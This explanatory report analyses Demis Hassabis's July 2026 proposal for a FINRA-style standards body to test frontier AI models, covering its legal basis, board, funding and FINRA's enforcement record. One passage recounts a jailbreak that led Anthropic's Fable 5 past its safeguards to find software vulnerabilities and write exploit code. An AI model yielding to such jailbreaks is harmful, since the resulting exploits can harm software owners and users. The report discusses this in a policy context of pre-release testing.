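# Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body: what it would do and how it would be set up

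## What Hassabis proposed in July 2026 and why then

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most capable AI models before their public release. In his essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls it a Standards Body. The federal government would oversee it, and the AI industry would probably pay most of its costs. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the dangers grew, the Standards Body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies.

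Hassabis was a chess prodigy and a video-game developer before he became a neuroscientist. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and he later won a Nobel Prize for work on proteins. He also had a clear stake in his proposal, because the Standards Body would test Google DeepMind's Gemini models along with competing models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) ended on the obvious worry about whether a body that the laboratories fund could ever tell them to stop.

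Three weeks later, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the company's chairman and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He has used the move to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). He is now further from daily management but remains a senior officer of a company that the Standards Body would regulate.

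### FINRA, and the confusion with the IAEA

Hassabis wants safeguards in place before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and he thinks it is probably only a few years off. The industry uses "frontier model" loosely for whatever is most capable at the moment, but Hassabis would count a model as Frontier-class if it passes certain thresholds on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI). The Standards Body would choose the benchmarks and keep revising them. Any organisation with such a model would be a Frontier Lab.

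His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the US. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. That agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. FINRA's authority comes from federal securities law. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

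Hassabis names FINRA in his essay and never mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear activities, so the essay does not support some accounts' description of the plan as inspired by the IAEA. FINRA is also the model in the published accounts of two interviews he gave to accompany the essay: Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* and InternetUA's *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of what he told The Economist. Neither account has him mentioning the IAEA.

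Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,

was the one who invoked the IAEA, not Hassabis. Two days after the essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. Hassabis wanted a body like FINRA. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, wanted a US-led international forum modeled on the IAEA. Attributing the IAEA model to Hassabis may be a simple mix-up, but it matters because the IAEA's members are states and it could not exist without a treaty among them. Hassabis's design needs only one government to begin, and he told The Economist that waiting for a global consensus could drag the process out.

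### The June interventions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order covered its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

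Officials had been alarmed by a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that these results were significant. The company reran the work on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but outsiders could check its claim, whereas the government's letter had given no details of its concern.

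Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

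Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. But Anthropic and the government had no agreed rule about how bad a finding must be before the government pulls a model. Anthropic made this complaint when it proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks. So a review before release would not, on its own, have prevented the June episode. A published pass mark might have helped, together with a procedure for flaws discovered after release. Hassabis does not set a pass mark, and he covers later flaws in a single sentence, which says that laboratories would work with the Standards Body on critical vulnerabilities after release.

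Within the month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told his staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to a report in The Information cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government cleared the model after further testing, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gave Thursday 9 July as the public launch date. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a framework for voluntary vetting, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that both companies were still pressing the administration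 to turn it into a fixed process.

Hassabis published five days after that launch date. He told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". But he had spent months briefing the administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and in May he told an audience at Stanford that he had some ideas about regulation and would probably present them later in the year. The June orders therefore seem to have affected the timing of the proposal more than the idea behind it. They showed that an administration which had resisted regulating AI would step in when it was frightened, and that it had no procedure for doing so.

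### His reasons and his timetable

Hassabis's case begins with competition, both among the companies and between the US and China. In the Stanford conversation, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, he called the situation a prisoners' dilemma. Even if every laboratory would prefer to test for longer, a laboratory that waits loses ground to one that does not. Each therefore has a reason to release early, although all of them would be better off if they all waited.

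The usual way out of a prisoners' dilemma is a rule that binds every player, because it removes the advantage of defecting. The Standards Body would start with a voluntary review, which does not remove that advantage, so the argument from the race supports the later, compulsory stage rather than the initial one. The compulsory stage would reach foreign developers only to the extent that they want to sell in the US.

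Hassabis also writes that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that even the experts disagree about what will happen. At Stanford he said that the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of the checks that are needed. That disagreement makes it hard to write the tests a testing organisation would need, and his answer is to revise them often. He told the same audience that a rule from two years ago would already be "ancient history", and in the essay he proposes changing the evaluations perhaps every quarter. He told The Economist that an ordinary government department could not move fast enough and would lack the resources, but he did not want a mere trade association either.

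The urgency comes from Hassabis's forecast that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, today's AI-driven cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones could be present in open-source models beyond any government's control. He described the current cyber risks to Axios as "warning shots". He has in mind open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down in an evening because the model ran on servers that it and its cloud partners controlled, but nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have copied. A check after release therefore comes too late to be of much use for open-weight models, which is probably the best argument for reviewing models before release, as Hassabis proposes.

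The 18-month figure is Hassabis's judgement, and Axios reports no calculation behind it. He added that the big laboratories' future models would bring risks too, not just the open ones. His timetable for the Standards Body was much shorter than the forecast, as he spoke of "months" and ideally wanted it working before the end of 2026.

### What the design states and what it omits

The essay is short, and many of its verbs are "could" and "should". The Axios interview fills a few of the gaps.

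| Feature | Stated in the essay | Added in the Axios interview | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation, much like FINRA | Answerable to the US government | Which agency oversees it; whether Congress must legislate |
| Board | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent majority, with Turing Award winners; seats for industry and government too | Size; who appoints members; rules on conflicts of interest |
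| Money | Substantial, and likely mostly from industry | Nothing further | The budget; how to divide the bill; who pays the rest |
| Coverage | Models above benchmark thresholds, open or closed, from any country; other models exempt | Nothing further | The benchmarks and thresholds; models that a laboratory uses only internally |
| Tests | Cybersecurity, biological and other high-risk capabilities; possibly deception and evasion of safeguards; later, tests that developers have not seen | Nothing further | What counts as a pass |
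| Timing of review | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Nothing further | Any minimum period; what happens if testing overruns |
| Compulsory stage | Could follow quickly once the protocol is "effective and robust" | Nothing further | Who decides that it is; penalties; appeals |
| Slowdown | Possible among Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary" | Could come if dangers mount | Who decides; the trigger; whether a laboratory may refuse |
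| Other countries | A starting point for shared international standards | European officials briefed in advance | How other governments would join |
| Start date | None | Within months, ideally before year-end | How much must be working by then |

Several news reports made the plan sound stricter than Hassabis's own wording. He writes that laboratories would share their models "up to" 30 days before release, so a laboratory that shared its model three days before launch would still comply. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) left out "up to", and a version that reads "at least 30 days" turns his maximum into a minimum.

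Some news reports differ from what Hassabis proposed. AFP's report, published in The Star as *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog*, describes a new "US agency" and says compliance would become mandatory once the tests prove reliable. FINRA is a private body, and Hassabis wrote only that formalisation "could quickly follow". The Next Web reports that the Standards Body would update its benchmarks each quarter, but he suggested "perhaps quarterly to start". It also reports that startups and academics would stay exempt. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models, which he says might come from startups or academia. A startup whose model passed the thresholds would be a Frontier Lab on the same terms as Google.

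## The legal form and the government overseer

Hassabis leaves open which federal agency would oversee the Standards Body and whether Congress would have to pass a law first. These are large omissions, because nearly everything that makes FINRA a regulator rather than a private association of brokers comes from a statute that covers only the securities business.

### How FINRA's authority works

The Maloney Act of 1938 added section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act, allowing an association of brokers and dealers to register with the SEC if it wrote rules for its members and disciplined those who broke them. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939. Firms could choose whether to join until 1983, when Congress made membership of a self-regulatory organisation compulsory for virtually all securities traders. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the SEC approved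 a merger between the Association and the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm and policy centre, recounts this history in a court brief attacking FINRA.

Compulsory membership makes FINRA's other powers effective. FINRA has only limited means of collecting a fine through the federal courts, but it can expel a broker from the industry. A person can't escape its authority by staying unregistered, either. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a firm owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

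The SEC controls both FINRA's rules and its punishments. FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which can later "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court of appeals. The dispute in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) had gone before FINRA, the SEC and two courts, and the judge called it a "procedural maze".

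FINRA's appeals process is also slow. FINRA fined the brokerage Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion in March 2022, and four years later the firm was still in court, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. An AI body could use the same sequence of appeals, but a frontier model is commercially current for only months, so at FINRA's pace a laboratory that won its case would do so long after its model was outdated.

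### What an AI body could copy without a new law

The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan doesn't need a statute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could incorporate a non-profit, sign contracts that oblige them to hand over models for testing, and agree on penalties for a member that cheats. A federal office could lend staff, or run the classified tests by agreement. But contracts don't bind a company that refuses to sign, and that may be the company whose model most needs testing. The members would also lack the protection from antitrust law that SEC supervision gives to securities self-regulators, which matters because they are rivals who might one day agree to delay their products.

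The SEC could not fill the gap with its present powers, because Section 15A lets it register associations of brokers and dealers, and AI laboratories are neither. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI body under the SEC. He is wrong to add that no other federal agency has a statute expressly allowing it to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, which would have been a reason to choose the SEC. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises the National Futures Association, a private self-regulator for the futures industry, and in 2020 Congress set up another such arrangement for horseracing.

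The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping control and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modelled the scheme on the regulation of the securities industry, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026). Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority. It proposes rules, which take effect only if the FTC approves them. It also investigates and punishes violations, but anyone it punishes can have an FTC judge review the case afresh, and the Commission can then do the same.

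Congress has already used the FINRA model outside finance, for horse racing, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission, which had never regulated the sport. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI statute, and opponents have been challenging it in court since 2021.

### The constitutional limit on private power

The main obstacle is the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, the government may not hand its authority to a private entity unless an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, disapprove or modify the entity's actions, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private non-profit help the Federal Communications Commission run a subsidy programme because the Commission still made the decisions.

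The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has twice ruled against the horseracing Authority under the doctrine. In November 2022 the court objected that the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, in words almost identical to those in the SEC's statute, and all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making provisions have upheld them.

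The Authority's enforcement powers are still in dispute. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) struck down its power to investigate, search, subpoena and fine people without the FTC's consent, holding that the FTC's chance to review penalties afterwards was not enough. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races*, a law firm's account of the litigation, highlights a comparison by the Fifth Circuit judges that matters for AI. They noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC can do none of this to the Authority. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, and on 28 August the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to take up the disagreement.

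FINRA has done better in court, with one exception. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The judges treated expulsion as a special case because it forces a firm to close, which the SEC cannot later reverse, the legal blog Notice & Comment reported. FINRA then changed its rules to match the ruling.

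The rest of Alpine's case went back to trial judge Beryl Howell, who rejected most of it on 23 April 2026. She ruled that the remaining claim, to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). On delegation, she found that FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC" at every stage, as quoted in AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

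An AI statute could probably satisfy these rulings, but it would have to let the overseer rewrite the Standards Body's tests and pass marks, bring its own cases and remove directors. It is harder to settle who decides that a model has failed. Keeping a model off the US market is less final than expelling a brokerage, since the developer can fix the model and try again. But in a race that laboratories measure in weeks, the developer could not recover the lost time. A cautious drafter would make the Standards Body's verdict a recommendation and have a federal official sign the order keeping the model off the market.

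The Department of Justice gives an example of a harmless recommendation. If the Authority punishes a jockey for striking a horse too often, on the evidence of a video, the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. The SEC, at least with its present staff, could not independently check a test of whether a model helps to build a biological weapon. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review of FINRA's cases is already "symbolic at best", because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled. An overseer that could not rerun the Standards Body's tests would be taking the results on trust, and a court might well conclude that the private body was making the decision.

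Opponents of FINRA also rely on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out who may appoint federal officers. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that FINRA is effectively a government agency, so its hearing officers must be appointed as the clause requires. Otherwise, it warns, Congress could remove any independent agency from the President's control by rebuilding it as a non-profit corporation. The foundation filed its brief in July 2026 in another challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, for which the D.C. Circuit had not yet scheduled argument. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the clause also covers the directors of any private body to which Congress has given government power.

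Judges have so far mostly found such bodies to be private. Howell held that FINRA is private, and the Fifth Circuit said the same of the horseracing Authority. But Howell relied on the fact that brokers founded FINRA's predecessor without government intervention, and FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) cites "a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". AI has no such tradition, and Hassabis wants the United States to establish the body. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government appointed most of its directors. The Standards Body would stay private only if any government seats on its board were a minority and the government did not choose most of the independent members.

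### The SEC, the Commerce Department or a new agency

The SEC has supervised self-regulators for decades but has no particular knowledge of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy still think a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable. The best reason to doubt it, which they also give, is that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would also be a prime target for spies, and little in the SEC's experience prepares it to guard against them.

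The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests AI models, so it could check the Standards Body's work by repeating its tests. But CAISI has no legal power over developers, and in 2026 it has lacked a settled director. The administration replaced its first choice, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then resigned in July after about three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily. Kahn reports a belief that CAISI had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. Replacing Burns because of his past employer is a bad sign for any overseer, since many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that build them.

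A new agency could combine technical staff with legal powers, but Congress would have to create it and it would then have to hire staff, while Hassabis wants to start within months. Of the two existing candidates, Commerce looks like a better choice than the SEC. Congress can give an office new powers in a single statute, as it did when it gave the FTC oversight of horseracing, while the SEC would need years to build a laboratory.

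None of the three would be independent of the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that had protected regulatory agencies' independence (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*). Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body with compulsory powers must answer to an agency that has the last word, and that agency must answer to the President. The FINRA form therefore loses much of its political appeal. It would still let the Standards Body pay market salaries and hire quickly, but it would not stop a determined White House from intervening in the decision on a particular model.

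### An aviation-style agency or nuclear-style peer review

Axios described Dario Amodei's plan as a federal agency with an immediate veto. That plan needs no private body. He modeled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers and can ground a fleet afterwards.

This approach has much in its favor. A government official would make the decision, so the private nondelegation doctrine would hardly apply. It would also remove the voluntary stage, in which a laboratory could gain by skipping the tests. That stage is the weak point in Hassabis's argument from the race. The agency would not have to employ every expert itself. The law lets the FAA delegate testing and inspection to qualified private people, including the manufacturers' own engineers, and an AI agency could use outside testers in the same way while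 keeping the decision. But a government agency that depends on a company's engineers can be as captive as a self-regulator. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The stronger objection is that Amodei's agency would have its veto before anyone knew how good the tests were, whereas Hassabis would make the tests compulsory only once they had proved effective. A statute could at least require the agency to publish its criteria and give reasons that a court could review, and the June order against Anthropic did neither, but the President could still dismiss the agency's head at will.

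Peer review with no legal powers is at the other extreme. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The inspectors know the work, and operators can be frank with them because the reports are confidential. Operators also share a motive to prevent another serious accident, since one anywhere would hurt them all. AI laboratories are in a similar position, because a catastrophe with one company's model would bring restrictions on all of them. They could copy INPO without an act of Congress, and the constitutional cases would not apply to it.

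Competition makes the comparison with INPO weaker. Most nuclear utilities had their own territories and lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor, whereas OpenAI has a strong reason to keep Google's engineers away from an unreleased model. INPO also worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every plant and can close it. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Commission shut it in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when the utility's top executives left in 1988 following INPO's complaints to the company's board.

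### Independent standards or public oversight first

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues that after *Slaughter* the President would control any federal AI regulator, including a FINRA for AI. Donald Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which Gadinis takes as a fair warning of that control. By September, the Treasury wanted the FINRA-style body to report to one of its own officials.

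Gadinis would rather build on what the companies already do. The major laboratories publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, but nobody independent checks that a laboratory followed its own procedure. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify compliance, modelled on international accounting. Accountants set up their own standards committee in 1973, and Gadinis calls it a "club" for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it was reformed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that funded it, and its members became full-time and left their firms. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto, but only over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

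This is an attractive way around the constitutional problem, because a board that only writes standards exercises no government power and has no members for the President to dismiss. But companies follow accounting standards because regulators require them to, and in Gadinis's own history the club reformed because the SEC withheld recognition. An AI board without such authority behind it might stay a club. A laboratory could also pass an audit of its procedures and still release a dangerous model, if the standard had missed the danger.

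Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wants AI to be governed mainly by public regulation, as he argues in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The 2008 crisis supports his view, because the companies that issued securities had paid the agencies that rated them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

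FINRA's origins also support Steele. Congress passed the main securities laws in 1933 and 1934 and created the SEC to enforce them. It provided for a brokers' association to share the work only in 1938, so the private regulator joined a public one that already had legal authority. Hassabis would start with the private body and voluntary tests and leave legislation until later. If Congress then failed to act, the United States would have a private AI standards body without a public regulator like the SEC.

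## The board, the staff and the money

If the private body is set up before the law, its board and finances will have to provide much of the independence a public regulator would otherwise supply. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money so that the Standards Body can attract world-class technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. His main safeguard against industry influence is the independent board majority he described to Axios, which would include Turing Award winners.

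Hassabis sets no rules for appointments, removals, terms of office, conflicts of interest or fees, and without them a promise of an independent majority means little.

The Turing Award, computing's highest prize, is good evidence that a candidate has expertise, but it doesn't show that they are independent of the industry. John Hennessy, who shared the 2017 award, became chairman of Alphabet in 2018. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for a decade, and Yann LeCun worked at Meta for even longer. Any of them might make a good director, but a rule based only on a candidate's current job would admit someone who still owned a large block of a laboratory's shares. The seats for open-source representatives have a similar problem. A company that releases open-weight models may be a Frontier Lab itself, or hope to become one, so its employees should be counted as industry members.

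### FINRA's board

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for its chief executive. Public governors therefore hold only half the seats, and the chief executive can tie a vote by siding with the industry governors. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James. A board with a majority of independents would be stricter than FINRA's, which Hassabis is copying.

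Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms. The board appoints everyone else, including the public governors, from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. Governors serve three-year terms and generally no more than two in a row. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows for a board of up to 25, with any extra seats going to public members.

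A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organisation, but may have worked in the industry in the past. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, two former heads of the SEC's trading and markets division and a former head of Ontario's securities regulator.

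Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call it "composition drift" when changing conflicts of interest among public members pull a board away from public priorities. Stoltmann and Edwards made a similar complaint about FINRA in 2017 in *FINRA Governance Review*, written for an association of lawyers who represent investors. They argued that six of 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts, according to Langton in *FINRA's public board members criticized for deep ties to investment industry*. One had previously sat on the same board as an industry governor. Another was co-chief executive of Bridgewater, a giant hedge fund, InvestmentNews reported in *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*.

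The association's members bring cases against brokers, so they had an interest in a tougher FINRA. Their list still shows how a board can meet a definition of "public" while filling up with people who share the industry's outlook. Padalka reports in *Finra Considers Claims of Public Governors' Conflicts* that Edwards wanted more governors who had worked as investor advocates.

The Standards Body would be more likely than FINRA to drift toward the industry's interests, because far fewer people understand frontier models and the laboratories have employed many of them. Letting the board choose its own successors would increase that risk. The overseer could instead appoint the directors, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. But the SEC replaced that board's chair after the changes of administration in 2021 and 2025, so this option would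 reduce the industry's influence while increasing the White House's. Outside bodies such as the National Academies could nominate the independent members, with the overseer choosing from a short list. The overseer would still need the power to remove directors, for the constitutional reasons above, but a statute could require it to show cause.

Even honest industry directors should not take part in decisions on individual cases. FINRA lets people from member firms help decide some disciplinary cases, which is tolerable when there are thousands of firms and those deciding rarely compete with the accused. There are only a handful of Frontier Labs, so a director from one of them would gain directly from a rival's delay and would learn a good deal about the rival's unreleased product.

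### What FINRA charges and spends

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it had expenses of $1.72 billion in 2025, about two-thirds of them for pay and benefits. It ended the year with about 3,700 employees, 500 fewer than a year earlier, after a voluntary buyout and other cuts. Those accounts include its subsidiaries, while FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) excludes them and projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026.

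Most of FINRA's income comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, its number of brokers and its trading volume. For 2026, FINRA expects $1.09 billion from these fees, $420 million from charges for particular services, such as registration and qualification exams, and $114 million mainly from exchanges that pay it to do regulatory work for them. In 2025, regulatory and service fees came to only about 0.18% of member firms' revenue, which was $776.8 billion according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

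FINRA's board must approve any new or higher fee and then file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The firms can object and seek political allies, but they have no veto. In a letter to FINRA's chief executive, Senator Hagerty (2026) attacked an SEC-approved fee increase of $450 million through 2029. He pointed out that the number of brokerages had fallen by a third since 2006, while FINRA's average pay and benefits had reached $233,500 per employee in 2023. By the time he wrote, FINRA had already approved $150 million in rebates because busy markets had brought in more revenue than it expected. A laboratory that disliked its bill or its test results could also seek a senator's support.

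FINRA sets its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, and it does not consider fines when it sets pay, so its staff have no financial reason to punish anyone. The Standards Body would need the same rule for any penalties, and probably for repeat-test charges, since it would otherwise have a financial interest in models failing.

### Why paying the examiner matters

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could approach several credit rating agencies and hire the one whose rating it liked best. An agency that was too strict lost the fee for that deal and risked losing the next one. Standards could slip without bribery if analysts knew where their business came from. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found in 2011 that agencies had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave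 its top rating in 2006.

The comparison with credit ratings fits some parts of Hassabis's plan better than others. Once the tests were compulsory, a laboratory couldn't take its model to a more lenient body, because there would be only one. During the voluntary stage, a laboratory could stop submitting models, and a new Standards Body trying to prove itself would badly want to keep its members. Hassabis also suggests that the Standards Body could promote "an ecosystem of third-party auditors". If laboratories chose and paid those auditors, they would recreate the market for credit ratings almost exactly. The Standards Body should assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never adopted the system.

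An examiner with no competitors to take its clients is still vulnerable, because it can lose a large part of its budget if one big payer leaves, and its staff may want jobs with the companies they test.

### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA's critics say it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Warren (2024) wrote to its chief executive after Bloomberg reported that FINRA had brought 426 enforcement actions in 2023, the fewest since its creation in 2007. Fines had fallen from $173.8 million in 2016 to $88.4 million. FINRA had issued press releases about only 10 of those cases, compared with 63 in 2015. Warren suspected that FINRA had deliberately loosened enforcement, starting with an efficiency programme in 2017.

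FINRA called that suggestion "dead wrong". Its spokesman said it had barred 3,640 people and expelled 130 firms between 2014 and 2023, so there were fewer offenders to pursue. He also said that other high-risk firms had left under scrutiny and that the industry was still complaining about excessive enforcement, according to Financial Planning's *Warren presses FINRA over declining broker enforcement actions*.

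FINRA's enforcement numbers could have fallen because the regulator became lazier or because the industry became cleaner, so the decline alone can't settle this argument. Warren's best evidence is that the SEC's enforcement numbers stayed fairly steady over the same years. The decline has not reversed. In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm and barred 187 people, against yearly averages of 13 firms and 364 people in the decade that its spokesman cited. Its fines came to $77.6 million, about 0.01% of member firms' revenue. That gives some support to Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, whom Kahn quotes as saying that some larger brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than proper compliance.

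The other well-known complaint is that FINRA did not use its public "restricted" label in the first year it was available. Since June 2023, FINRA has been able to apply the label to a brokerage if the firm or its brokers have a serious history of misconduct. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that qualified in the first year but found that FINRA had labeled none of them. FINRA would not say whether it had restricted any firm and replied that the process "is ongoing" (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*).

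SLCG often provides expert testimony for investors, and there is a more charitable explanation for the missing labels. In 2022 FINRA gave firms near the threshold a one-time chance to dismiss brokers with bad records within 30 days. Lawyers for brokerages told Rozen that their clients had done all they could to stay below the threshold. If so, either the threat of the label was working or firms had learned to manage the number that triggers it, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

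FINRA later used the power in February 2026, when it designated a New York brokerage as restricted and demanded a deposit of $1,851,000. On 14 July, the day Hassabis published his essay, FINRA's own hearing officer sent the case back to the staff who had made the decision. She gave her reasons in *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026). The staff had used a method that the rule does not describe, and the firm had not seen the calculations. They had first asked for $1,135,000, then discovered that their software was using the wrong financial quarters, and raised the figure by 63% without telling the firm why.

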